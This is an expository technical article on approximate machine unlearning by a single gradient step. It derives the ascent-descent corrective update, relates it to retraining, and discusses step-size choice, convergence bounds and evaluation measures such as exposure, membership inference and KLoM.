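# Approximate machine unlearning by one gradient step: ascent on removed data, descent on retained or corrected data

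## What it means to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it resembles the model that training without certain data would have produced. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work responded to European data-protection law, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. One family of methods updates the model's parameters once, raising the error on the removed data and lowering it on retained or corrected data. This update takes far less computation than full training. Whether it works depends on the standard of comparison, and researchers have used quite different standards.

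Suppose a company trains a text-completion model on its customers' emails, and several of those emails contain one customer's telephone number. Anyone who later types "My telephone number is" may get that number back. Even small models carry this risk. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a network on the result. The network had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the text word for word, yet it completed the number when given the opening of the sentence and the first three digits. If the customer objects, the company can delete the emails from its servers, but the trained parameters will still carry the emails' effect.

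### Loss, gradient and curvature

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts a training example z. For a text model the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the character that actually comes next. Training searches for the θ that makes the total over the training set D as small as possible:

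L(θ; D) = Σ ℓ(z, θ) + λΩ(θ), where the sum runs over every z in D.

The last term is regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Ω(θ) is commonly half the squared length of θ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of slopes of the loss, one per parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction by replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Gradient ascent replaces θ with θ + η∇L(θ) to increase the loss. In practice, each training step uses the gradient on a small random batch of examples, and training passes through the whole dataset many times.

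The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The gradient changes quickly in directions of high curvature and slowly in flat ones, but plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate for all of them. Using the Hessian, one could choose better steps, but for a network with 3.3 million parameters, small by current standards, it has about eleven trillion entries.

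A loss is convex if its curvature is never negative, like a bowl that may have a flat floor. It is strongly convex if the curvature is at least some α > 0 in every direction, which rules out the flat floor and leaves exactly one minimum. Adding the squared-length penalty makes the loss of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, strongly convex, because the penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction. The loss of a neural network is not convex. It has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

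### The retrained model as the target

The emails with the telephone number are the removed data (most papers say "forget set"), and all the other training examples are the retained data ("retain set"). The company can drop the affected emails or replace them with corrected data, which are copies with a harmless phrase in place of the number. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) proposed such replacements in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* because leaked details often spread over many records, and removing all of those records lowers the model's accuracy. In a text model, each character is both context for later characters and a prediction target, so a correction has to change both the inputs and the labels.

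Training from scratch on the retained data, plus any corrected data, gives the retrained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim at this model. They object that much work on language models counts a failure to answer as success. Triantafillou and colleagues make a similar distinction with different terms. They call approximating the retrained model "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the removed data are only samples. The two papers disagree here about terminology, but both use the retrained model as the standard when somebody asks for particular records to be removed, as the customer with the telephone number does.

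Making a model do badly on the removed data is a different goal from removing the data's influence, and often the wrong one. Take an ordinary photograph of a cat from a training set with thousands of cats. A model that never saw this photograph will still label it a cat, because it has learned from the others. But if somebody labelled a photograph of a cat "chair", only a model trained on that example will predict "chair". Feldman's memorisation score, which Triantafillou and colleagues use to make this point, is the probability that a model trained with the example predicts its label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. The score is close to zero for the ordinary cat and close to one for the mislabelled one. If the removed examples have scores near zero, and removing them hardly affects predictions on anything else, unlearning should leave the model almost unchanged.

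If the removed data are chosen at random, the retrained model should do about as well on them as on test data, because it has seen neither. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, show that the probability that its accuracy on n randomly removed examples differs from its test accuracy by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For 1,000 removed examples and a gap of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3 per cent. So if the retrained model classifies 90 per cent of new images correctly, it will almost certainly classify close to 90 per cent of the removed ones correctly too, and an update that lowers that figure to 20 per cent is far from reproducing the retrained model's behaviour.

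The telephone number is the opposite extreme. Nothing in the other emails helps to predict its digits, so the retrained model would rank it more or less at random among all numbers of the same length. The loss on it therefore has to rise a long way, but only to its level under the retrained model. Nobody knows that level without retraining, which Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call the missing targets problem. Because of this problem, *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which removes selected people's clips from a model that recognises engagement, trains a reference model from scratch for each removal. An update can easily ruin predictions on the removed people without bringing the model any closer to that reference.

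### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training is random. It usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) points out that even with both held fixed, small rounding differences in the hardware can lead to different final parameters. Speaking of "the" retrained model is therefore a simplification, and the target is strictly the distribution of models that repeated retraining would produce.

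Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, call a removal procedure exact if its predictions on every input follow the same distribution as those of a model retrained without the removed data. Retraining from scratch is exact by definition. Sharding is also exact. It splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. After a removal request, it retrains only the models whose parts contained removed data. However, Warnecke and colleagues calculate that with 20 parts, changes to as few as 150 data points are enough to affect all of them, so every model has to be retrained.

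Approximate unlearning settles for closeness. A common definition comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a result can reveal about any one record. It requires, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other. For convex models there are fast methods that provably meet such a bound. For deep networks trained in the ordinary way researchers mostly have to rely on tests.

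One reason to accept an approximation is the cost of retraining. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost over $100 million, and no company will spend that much to remove one telephone number. Retraining may also be impossible because the original data is gone. Warnecke and colleagues note that privacy rules can prevent a company from keeping the data indefinitely, and that the live conversations a chatbot learned from may no longer be available. A corrective update can be computed from the affected records alone.

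### Measuring the distance to the target

The most literal measure is the straight-line distance between the parameters of the unlearned model and those of the retrained model, which Thudi and colleagues call verification error. As it shrinks to zero, the models' outputs converge too, because a network's outputs vary continuously with its parameters. The converse does not hold, since renumbering the units in a hidden layer gives a network that computes the same function, yet the two sets of parameters can be far apart. Measuring verification error also requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid, and the result depends on which random run of retraining is used for comparison.

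The gradient residual is the gradient of the retraining objective (the loss on the retained and corrected data plus the penalty) at the unlearned model, so computing it requires no retrained model. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero. If the objective is strongly convex with curvature at least α, the distance to the retrained model is at most the length of the residual divided by α, so a small residual means a small error. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses this to decide when to retrain. The method adds random noise of scale σ to the training objective, which masks small differences between models, and it allows a total residual of σε/c, where c depends on δ. Each removal adds to the total, and the model needs retraining once the total reaches this limit. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is only about σ/32.

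The residual can be badly misleading for neural networks. If a network has little regularisation and fits all its training examples almost perfectly, its gradient on the retained data is near zero before any data is removed, so it would pass the test with the telephone number still in place.

Membership inference tests unlearning through a model's outputs. An attacker receives an unlearned model and an example, and has to guess whether the model trained on the example and then unlearned it, or never saw it. If unlearning matched retraining perfectly, no attacker could do better than chance. But the results depend heavily on the attack. Hayes and colleagues compared attacks that apply one rule to all examples with attacks that fit a separate rule to each example, and many methods that looked private under the first kind failed under the second. They also found that two leading methods increased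 leakage for more than half of the retained training examples, which a test of only the removed data would miss. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses this division into population-level and example-level attacks.

A failed attack may thus reflect a weak attacker or a ruined model. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the same output for every input. The attacker learns nothing from it and scores 50 per cent, the same score as under perfect unlearning. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, gradient ascent with too high a learning rate lowered the attack's score to almost 50 per cent, but the model's accuracy on unseen images also dropped by 20 per cent. Thudi and colleagues found no consistent relation between a membership-inference score and verification error, with correlations of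 −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

For memorised strings there is a more specific score, the exposure of Carlini and colleagues. Let Q be the set of all strings that the secret could have been, and rank them by the probability that the model gives them. If the true secret has rank r, then

exposure = log₂|Q| − log₂ r.

For a nine-digit number, Q has a billion members, and exposure runs from about 30 for first place down to 0 for last. In one test, the inserted number 281265017 ranked first, and similar numbers such as 281265117 ranked just below it. A number the model has never seen should be equally likely to take any rank, which gives a median exposure of 1. An exposure of exactly zero therefore does not prove a clean removal, because an unseen number is as unlikely to rank last as first.

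Exposure values also depend on the candidate set, so one cannot directly compare the exposure of a five-digit secret with that of a twenty-digit one. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) repeats this caution but still uses the score. Ranking every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Carlini and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the scores of a sample and estimate the rank from that. The resulting exposure estimate has no upper limit and can exceed the true maximum. Exposure also concerns only a single string, so a model can have low exposure and be useless for everything else.

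KLoM (KL divergence of margins) comes closest to treating the target as a distribution. Georgiev and colleagues train 100 models without the removed data and another 100 on all the data, then apply the unlearning method to each of the second 100. For a given example, they record each model's margin, the amount by which the score for the correct class exceeds the scores for the others. They clip the margins to the range from −100 to 100, sort them into 20 bins, and compare the two histograms by their KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the share of retrained models in a bin and q is the share of unlearned ones. A score of zero means the histograms coincide. Where a bin is empty in only one histogram, they give it a share of 0.00001 to keep the ratio finite, which caps the score at about 12. The comparison covers removed, retained and unseen examples, so a ruined model cannot pass, although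 it can pass a membership inference test.

KLoM requires 200 full training runs plus 100 runs of the unlearning method, so it is practical only for fairly small networks. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues use it on image classifiers, also with 100 models on each side of the comparison. Differences that fall within one bin do not affect the score, and the cap hides how far off the worst cases are. KLoM also evaluates a method over many runs, so the one model that the company puts back into service may be better or worse than the method's score suggests.

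## The corrective update and why its first step is special

To correct a model in one step, Warnecke and colleagues compute two gradients at its trained parameters θ*. Let g_F be the sum of ∇ℓ(z, θ*) over the removed data F, and g_C the same sum over the corrected data C. The new parameters are

θ_new = θ* − τ (g_C − g_F),

where the unlearning rate τ is a small positive number. The term −τg_C is ordinary gradient descent on the corrected data, and +τg_F is gradient ascent on the removed data. Nothing else enters the formula. If a telephone number affects 200 training examples, the update takes 400 example gradients, whether the training set has ten thousand examples or ten million.

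The corrective update needs ascent on the old data as well as descent on the corrected data. Suppose a customer files a correction whose new values are the same as the old ones. Retraining would give the same model as before, and the corrective update would also leave the model unchanged, because g_C equals g_F and the step is zero. Descent on C alone would still move the parameters, as if the customer's records now counted twice.

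### The derivation

Warnecke and colleagues start from a reweighted objective. To the original loss L(θ; D) they add the corrected examples with weight ε and subtract the removed ones with the same weight:

L_ε(θ) = L(θ; D) + ε Σ ℓ(z, θ) over C − ε Σ ℓ(z, θ) over F.

At ε = 0, this is the company's original training objective. At ε = 1, the removed examples cancel out and the corrected ones take their place, so the minimum of L₁ is exactly the retrained model.

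The approximation comes with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the curved loss surface by its tangent plane at θ*. For a change Δ in the parameters,

L_ε(θ* + Δ) ≈ L_ε(θ*) + Δ · [∇L(θ*; D) + ε(g_C − g_F)].

If training has reached a minimum of the original objective, ∇L(θ*; D) is zero. Only the gradients of the affected examples remain, so the update does not need the retained data.

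The corrected model minimises L_ε, so its L_ε must be lower than at θ*, and therefore Δ · (g_C − g_F) must be negative. A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a Δ of given length, it is lowest when the cosine is −1, that is, when Δ points exactly opposite to g_C − g_F. This gives the direction of the update but not its length, because a sloping tangent plane has no lowest point, so Warnecke and colleagues set the length with a manually chosen τ.

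The last inference is weaker than it looks, because any Δ at more than a right angle to g_C − g_F makes the dot product negative, and half of all directions meet that condition. With a convex loss, the retrained model lies in that half, but usually not in the direction of steepest descent. Warnecke and colleagues call the direction optimal, which can only mean that it lowers the corrected objective fastest over a very short distance.

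Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, define steepest descent as the step that lowers an objective most among all steps within a small distance of the current parameters, so the step depends on how distance is measured. Here it is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between parameter vectors, a choice they call arbitrary because it treats every parameter as equally important. For example, suppose a linear model predicts house prices from the number of rooms and the distance to the nearest station. Measuring the distance to the station in metres instead of kilometres multiplies the gradient for its weight by 1,000. Each unit of the new weight is also worth 1,000 units of the old one, so the same τ changes the effect of station distance on price by a million times as much, while the change in the effect of rooms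 stays the same. Apart from the effect of the penalty term, retraining would give the same predicted prices in either unit.

Huang and colleagues prefer to measure distance by how much the model's outputs on the retained data change, which brings an inverse Hessian into the step. They also minimise a different objective, the divergence between the outputs of the retrained and updated models. With that objective, even the Euclidean version of their step multiplies the ascent part by a matrix that the update of Warnecke and colleagues lacks. The steepest direction therefore depends on both the objective and the distance measure.

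The tangent plane is also accurate only near θ*, and the retrained model can be far from there even when few examples are removed. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) construct an example where the removed share of the data can be arbitrarily small. Each input has one coordinate that reveals the label, a shortcut, and two more whose product has the label's sign in the retained data and the opposite sign in the removed data. The removed examples have much larger values in those two coordinates, so they cancel the retained examples' signal over the full dataset. A model trained on everything relies on the shortcut and never learns the product. A model retrained without the removed examples learns the product, and the shortcut's share of its features shrinks towards zero. Gradient ascent on the removed examples eventually reaches the retrained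 model's balance of features, but in the worst cases it needs almost as much training time as starting again.

This example uses an artificial dataset and a tiny model, and it doesn't show how often such switches happen. But it does rule out the general claim that removing a small amount of data needs only a small step.

### Deletion, new values, new labels and dropped features

The same formula covers several kinds of request, with different choices of F and C. For plain deletion, C is empty and the update is pure gradient ascent, θ_new = θ* + τg_F. For a feature change, C contains the same examples with a new value for that feature. Warnecke and colleagues suggest replacing a credit card number with random digits, or a person's race in a credit-scoring system with a neutral value. For a label change, C contains the same features with new labels. For the telephone number, C contains both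 kinds of change.

Logistic regression shows how much these requests differ. For an example with features x and a label y of 0 or 1, the gradient of the loss is (p − y)x, where p is the probability that the model gives to label 1. Suppose y = 1 and p = 0.95. Deleting the example changes the parameters by −0.05τx. Changing its label to 0 gives g_C = 0.95x and g_F = −0.05x, so the parameters change by −τx, which is 20 times as far. Deletion only ascends the small gradient of an example that the model already fits well, whereas correction also descends the large gradient of an example that the model now gets wrong. If the correction instead changes the features to x′, with prediction p′, the difference of gradients is (p′ − y)x′ − (p − y)x, and its direction depends on both versions of the example.

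If a feature is dropped altogether, the retrained model has fewer inputs, and one cannot subtract parameter vectors of different lengths. Warnecke and colleagues avoid this problem with a lemma. If a model first takes weighted sums of its inputs, an input of zero contributes the same as a missing input. So F consists of every example in which the feature is not zero, and C of the same examples with the feature set to zero. After the update, the company deletes the weights attached to that input. This works for linear models and for networks whose first layer takes weighted sums of separate inputs.

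If a feature is non-zero in most records, most of the dataset goes into F, and the update loses much of its computational advantage.

### Why ascent on removed data is a step of retraining

The derivation makes the update look like a rough approximation. At an exact optimum, however, its direction is no approximation at all.

Split the training data into the retained data R and the removed data F, and let g_R be the summed gradient on R. At a minimum of the full objective the total gradient is zero:

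g_R + g_F + λ∇Ω(θ*) = 0.

Retraining without F minimises the loss on R plus the same penalty. The gradient of that objective at θ* is g_R + λ∇Ω(θ*), which equals −g_F by the equation above. A descent step on the retraining objective with learning rate τ therefore changes the parameters by −τ(−g_F) = +τg_F, which is the ascent step on the removed data with the same learning rate.

Corrected data only add g_C to both sides, so the gradient of the retraining objective becomes g_C − g_F. The corrective update is then the first step of gradient descent on that objective, starting from the old model and using all the data at once. Warnecke and colleagues prove this while deriving their error bounds. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, had already used the deletion case so that a company that no longer has the retained data can still obtain their gradient,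 by computing the gradient on the removed examples and changing its sign.

People who work on language models often justify gradient ascent differently. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a way to approximately revert training on the removed data by raising the loss on them. The identity, by contrast, holds at any exact optimum, however the model reached it. The gradients from the removed data and from everything else sum to zero there, so dropping the removed data's gradient leaves only the gradient from everything else.

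At the first step, ascent on the removed data and descent on the retained data therefore give the same update vector, provided the losses are summed and the penalty is included. Doing both at once is the same as doubling τ.

Estimating a mean is the smallest example that shows all this. The model has one parameter θ, the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)², with no penalty. The gradient for each point is θ − x. The total loss is lowest at the mean of the data, so training on all four points gives θ* = 4. If someone asks for the 10 to be removed, retraining on the other three points gives their mean, 2.

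At θ = 4 the gradient on the removed point is 4 − 10 = −6. The gradients on the retained points are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. They are equal and opposite, as they have to be at an optimum. Ascent on the removed point gives

θ_new = 4 + τ(−6) = 4 − 6τ.

With τ = 1/3 the result is exactly 2, the retrained model. With τ = 0.1 it is 3.4, which is closer than the old model but still leaves most of the distance to cover. With τ = 1 the step goes in the right direction but too far, and the result is −2, twice as far from the target as the old model was.

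The loss on the removed point, 10, does not reveal this. It is 18 under the original model, 32 under the retrained model and 72 at θ = −2. Someone who judged the update by how badly the model fits the removed point would therefore choose θ = −2, the worst of the three.

Now suppose the customer wants the 10 replaced by 2. The corrected data are 1, 2, 3 and 2, whose mean is again 2. The gradient on the corrected point is 4 − 2 = 2, so g_C − g_F = 2 − (−6) = 8. The update gives 4 − 8τ, which equals 2 exactly when τ = 1/4. The start and the target are the same as before, but the best τ differs because four points now contribute curvature to the retraining objective instead of three.

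### The same identity with averaged losses

Most software averages the loss over examples instead of summing it. The usual descent-ascent objective for language models, which *SIMU* (2025) lists as gradient difference, is the mean loss on the retained data minus the mean loss on the removed data. One descent step on this objective moves the parameters in the direction opposite to ḡ_R − ḡ_F, the difference between the two mean gradients.

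Let N be the total number of training examples and m the number removed. If training minimised the average loss plus a penalty, then at the optimum

((N − m)/N) ḡ_R + (m/N) ḡ_F + λ∇Ω(θ*) = 0.

Retraining minimises the average over the N − m retained examples plus the same penalty, so its gradient at θ* is ḡ_R + λ∇Ω(θ*). Solving the first equation for the penalty term and inserting it in the second gives

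∇L_retrain(θ*) = (m/N)(ḡ_R − ḡ_F).

The averaged descent-ascent step therefore also has exactly the right direction at the optimum, but it is N/m times as long as a descent step on the retraining objective at the same learning rate. If the company removes 1 per cent of its data, the factor is 100, and a learning rate of 0.01 has the effect of a learning rate of 1. If it removes a single example out of 50,000, the factor is 50,000.

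In the mean example, the average retained gradient is 2 and the removed gradient is −6. The difference is 8, and a quarter of that is 2, which is the gradient of the averaged retraining objective at θ = 4. The descent-ascent step is four times as long as a gradient step on that objective because one point in four is removed.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues report that such methods are extremely sensitive to the learning rate. This factor may be part of the reason, because it changes with every request. A learning rate that suits the removal of 10 per cent of the data gives an effective step ten times as long when the next request concerns 1 per cent. Multiplying the objective by m/N would correct for this at the first step. The same rescaling applies to corrected data. There the count stays at N, and the retraining gradient is m/N times the difference between the mean gradients on the corrected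 and the removed examples.

Averaging also changes the retraining objective when there is a penalty. Each retained example now counts for 1/(N − m) instead of 1/N, while the penalty keeps its weight, so the data count slightly more relative to the penalty. Ascent on the removed data alone doesn't account for this shift, so the retained-data term in the difference is necessary here. Without a penalty, ḡ_R is −m/(N − m) times ḡ_F, and ascent on the removed data alone has the right direction again.

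The penalty also explains an apparent contradiction. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that, in logistic regression with correlated data, descent-ascent can harm the model from the first step. But their objective is the mean retained loss minus the mean removed loss, plus a squared-length penalty on the weights w. At the optimum, its gradient is N/m times the retraining gradient, plus an extra term λw. This term is not part of the identity, and it shrinks the weights towards zero.

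In an extreme version of their setting, the model has only one weight and all the examples are identical. Removing some of them leaves the average loss unchanged, so the retrained model is the same as the old one. The two mean gradients are equal, so their difference is zero and, by the identity, the model should not move. The extra λw moves it anyway, which is an error. The formula in *SIMU* avoids this particular error at the first step by leaving the penalty out of the descent-ascent objective.

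### What changes away from the optimum

Both identities rest on the full gradient being zero. At any other point there is a leftover, ∇L(θ; D), and the summed version becomes

gradient of the retraining objective = ∇L(θ; D) + g_C − g_F,

with all the gradients taken at the current θ. The corrective update contains the last two terms and lacks the first. This matters as soon as the parameters have moved, and also if training never reached an optimum.

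The update itself causes the first problem. In the mean example, a step with τ = 0.1 moves θ to 3.4. The full gradient there is −2.4, because the removed gradient has gone from −6 to −6.6 and the retained gradient from 6 to 4.2, so a second ascent step would no longer be a step of retraining. At the target, θ = 2, the retained gradient is zero but the removed gradient is −8, so ascent would continue past it. The averaged descent-ascent direction would not stop there either, since (θ − 2) − (θ − 10) = 8 for every θ.

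Classifiers have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues derive that in a linear classifier, the ascent gradient on an example approaches a constant size once the model stops predicting that example's label, so the steps do not shrink as the removal succeeds.

Early stopping makes the target ambiguous. Suppose the company trains the mean from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.05 and stops after two steps, at θ = 1.44. The two unlearning steps coincide at the optimum, but here they go in opposite directions. The retained gradient is −1.68, so descent on the retained data raises θ towards 2. The removed gradient is −8.56, so ascent on the removed point lowers θ.

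Whether ascent or descent is right depends on how long retraining would run. If it would run until it converged, the target is 2, and descent is right. If it would also stop after two steps, it would end at 0.555, and ascent is right. The second target is arguably fairer, since the company's actual training procedure would have produced it without the 10.

Golatkar and colleagues take this second view. For quadratic losses, they derive a correction that depends on training time and reduces to a simpler formula only when training has converged. They tested it on a logistic regression stopped after 10 epochs, or passes through the data. The model had not yet converged, so it was critical to use the version that includes training time.

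Neural network training usually stops short of an exact optimum, and for small removals the leftover gradient can easily be larger than the correction. Suppose the average gradient over 50,000 examples has length 0.001, so the summed gradient has length 50. If one removed example has a gradient of length 5, a descent step on the retained data is mostly further training, and the removal contributes only a small part. An ascent step on the removed example includes none of that further training. The two methods can therefore behave very differently on a real network, even though their first steps are the same in theory.

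Huang and colleagues also need the optimum at more than one step. Their derivation assumes that the current model exactly minimises a loss in which the removed examples have adjustable weights. For the original model, this only means that training converged. For later models in the sequence, it is a strong assumption, because there is no reason to expect an ordinary gradient step to reach such a minimum.

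### Choosing the unlearning rate

In the mean example, the exact τ was one over the total curvature of the retraining objective, which gave 1/3 with three points left and 1/4 with four. With summed losses, each example adds curvature, so τ has to shrink as the dataset grows. For a mean of 50,000 numbers, τ would be about 0.00002. Warnecke and colleagues use the same value for a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The match is partly luck, since a network's curvature is not 1 per example, but it gives an idea of the scale.

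Nobody knows the curvature of a large network well enough to calculate τ, so people search for it. Warnecke and colleagues calibrate it with a measure of unlearning success, such as exposure for a memorised number. The gradient stays fixed during the search, so trying a new τ takes only one addition to the parameters and one evaluation.

In *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2024) apply this idea to much larger models, including CLIP, which matches images with captions. To remove a celebrity, they compute the gradients once, pick a single layer, and try ten step sizes by binary search, looking for low accuracy on that person with little loss elsewhere. For one version of CLIP, accuracy on the removed person fell from 73 per cent to zero, while accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, fell from 60.1 to 60.0 per cent. Accuracy on a set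 of 100 celebrities fell from 61.4 to 58.3 per cent.

This step has the form of a corrective step, but the identities do not apply to it. Cai and colleagues look for a layer in which the gradients on removed and retained data are nearly at right angles. No such layer could exist at an exact optimum without a penalty, because the two gradients would be exactly opposite in every layer. They also use a different loss on the removed data from the one used in training, because the training loss removed the data poorly, and their retained data are a sample of about 7,900 images from a collection of 400 million. Their search rewards low accuracy on the person without checking how accurate a retrained CLIP would be. A good result therefore shows that one gradient can be enough to suppress a name, but not that the step follows the path of retraining.

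A search over τ also may not find a value that suits every parameter. The mean example does not show this limit because it has only one parameter. In a model with two parameters that do not affect each other, the retraining objective might have curvature 3 in one direction and 300 in the other. The exact τ is then 1/3 for the first parameter and 1/300 for the second. With τ = 1/3, the second parameter overshoots and ends up 99 times as far from its target as it started. With τ = 1/300, it reaches its target exactly, but the first parameter moves only 1 per cent of the way to its own. No single τ is exact for both, and dividing each direction by its own curvature requires the inverse Hessian. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses a single ascent step without the Hessian, and its proofs of success also depend on a carefully chosen step size.

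## When one step is sure to move toward the retrained model

An inexact corrective update can still be useful if it moves the model closer to the retrained model. It is certain to do so when τ is small enough and the loss is both strongly convex, with curvature of at least α, and smooth, with curvature of at most β. The loss for logistic regression with a squared-length penalty is both strongly convex and smooth.

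### The contraction argument

Let J be the retraining objective and θ_R its minimum, the retrained model. If training reached an exact optimum θ*, the corrective update is a gradient step on J:

θ_new = θ* − τ∇J(θ*).

The gradient of J is zero at θ_R, and along the straight line from θ_R to θ* it changes at a rate that depends on the curvature. With H̄ for the average Hessian on that line, ∇J(θ*) = H̄(θ* − θ_R), and therefore

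θ_new − θ_R = (I − τH̄)(θ* − θ_R),

where I is the identity matrix. In a direction with curvature h, the step multiplies the error by 1 − τh. Every h lies between α and β, so if τ is below 2/β, this factor is between −1 and 1 in all directions and the distance has to shrink.

The step size τ = 2/(α + β) gives the best worst-case guarantee. Let k = β/α be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. After the step, a fraction (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the error remains in the flattest direction, and the step overshoots by the same fraction in the steepest direction. If k is 10, the distance to the retrained model falls to at most 82 per cent of its earlier value. If k is 1,000, the bound is 99.8 per cent, so the guaranteed reduction is only about 0.2 per cent. Logistic regression with a weak penalty can easily have a k this large, because the penalty supplies almost all of the curvature in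 some directions.

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) base the unlearning method in *Descent-to-Delete* on this factor. They take the factor from the standard theory of gradient descent and state it only for τ = 2/(α + β). After each request, their method continues from the current model with a fixed number of gradient steps on the updated dataset. Their theorem also covers the case of a single step.

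The step ends closer to the retrained model no matter how much data is removed, even half of a company's records, but the argument requires the original model to be at the exact optimum. If training stopped early, the corrective update omits the leftover gradient r = ∇L(θ; D), and the new distance can be larger by up to τ‖r‖. For τ up to 2/(α + β), the step is then sure to help only if ‖r‖ is smaller than α times the distance to the retrained model. That distance is shorter for smaller removals, so they require training closer to the optimum.

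The same problem arises with a second request, because after one corrective update the model is no longer at a minimum. Neel and colleagues avoid it by computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step. This requires N example gradients instead of a few hundred, but the error does not build up. Suppose the loss is an average over examples and no example's gradient is longer than G. Removing one example then moves the minimum by at most 2G/(αN). With one step per request, the model stays within 2(k − 1)G/(αN) of the current minimum, however many requests arrive, provided the dataset never shrinks below half its original size.

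### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, and its retraining objective has curvature 10 in the first and 1 in the second. The gradient on the removed data is (1, 1), so the corrective update moves both weights by τ. The retrained model differs from the old one by (0.1, 1), because each component of the gradient is divided by its own curvature. The angle between the step and this displacement is about 39 degrees, and no choice of τ can remove it.

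The effect τ can have depends on which quantity one wants to reduce. The table covers the distance to the retrained model, the excess loss (the retraining loss minus its minimum) and the length of the gradient residual.

| Unlearning rate τ | Distance in weights | Excess loss | Gradient residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old model) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.41 |
| 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.18 (2/11) | 0.82 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
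| 0.55 | 0.64 | 1.11 | 4.52 |

The model with τ = 0.55 is the closest in weights to the retrained model, but it is twice as bad on the retained data as the uncorrected model. The first weight should have moved by 0.1 and moved by 0.55. This overshoot adds less to the distance than the second weight's move removes, but the loss counts squared error in the first weight ten times as heavily as in the second. The value 0.55 is also well above 2/β = 0.2, so the contraction argument does not cover it, and the distance falls only because the gradient on the removed data happens to point this way.

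The τ that minimises the retraining loss along the step, 2/11, equals 2/(α + β) here, and the distance falls by exactly the guaranteed factor of 9/11. On other quadratic losses the two values can differ, but the τ that minimises the loss always brings the weights closer to the retrained model's. A τ that brings the weights closer can still raise the loss, as τ = 0.55 does. Someone choosing τ should therefore use the retraining loss, even if the goal is to match the retrained model's parameters.

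### Choosing τ without a retrained model

If the company still has the retained data, it can evaluate the retraining loss at several values of τ and keep the best. It doesn't need to know the minimum, which is the same for every τ. There is also a direct formula. For a quadratic loss with Hessian H and g = g_C − g_F, the best value is

τ = (g · g)/(g · Hg),

which gives 2/11 in the example. Computing Hg takes about as much work as a few gradients over the retained data and never requires the full Hessian. A random sample of the retained data makes both methods cheaper, though for a small removal the sampling error may be larger than the improvement.

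Without the retained data, τ has to be set from known limits on the curvature. Warnecke and colleagues recommend a value on the order of 1/(γN), where γ is the largest curvature that one example can contribute. In logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, γ is 1/4, so τ would be 0.0004 for a model with 10,000 training examples. Unless the penalty is extremely strong, this value is below 2/β and therefore safe. It is probably too cautious, because it is based on the worst case, in which every example has the largest possible curvature in the same direction.

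Choosing τ by tests on the removed data is riskier, because a step that overshoots the retrained model can score better than one that reaches it. The τ that minimizes exposure pushes it below what an unseen telephone number would typically score. Warnecke and colleagues tried three replacement texts for each number, kept the one with the lowest exposure, and reached values below 0.001. A number the model had never seen would score that low about once in 1,400 cases.

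Tran and Woo (2026) propose a different test in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*. They train the unlearned model on the removed data again and add up how far its loss is above the minimum at each training step, treating a larger total as better. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, gradient descent with their step size relearns the removed number in one step, so the total is just the initial loss. Maximising it would again select the overshoot. The measure could still serve as a check if one knew the total for the retrained model.

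### From a small residual to a certificate

Certified unlearning means unlearning with a proof that the (ε, δ) condition holds. A model can fail this condition even if its weights are close to the retrained model's. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a linear regression in which each training example has a feature that is zero in all the others. Training with a penalty gives that feature a non-zero weight only if its example was in the data. If a removal method shrinks the weight to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the weight can tell that the example was in the data.

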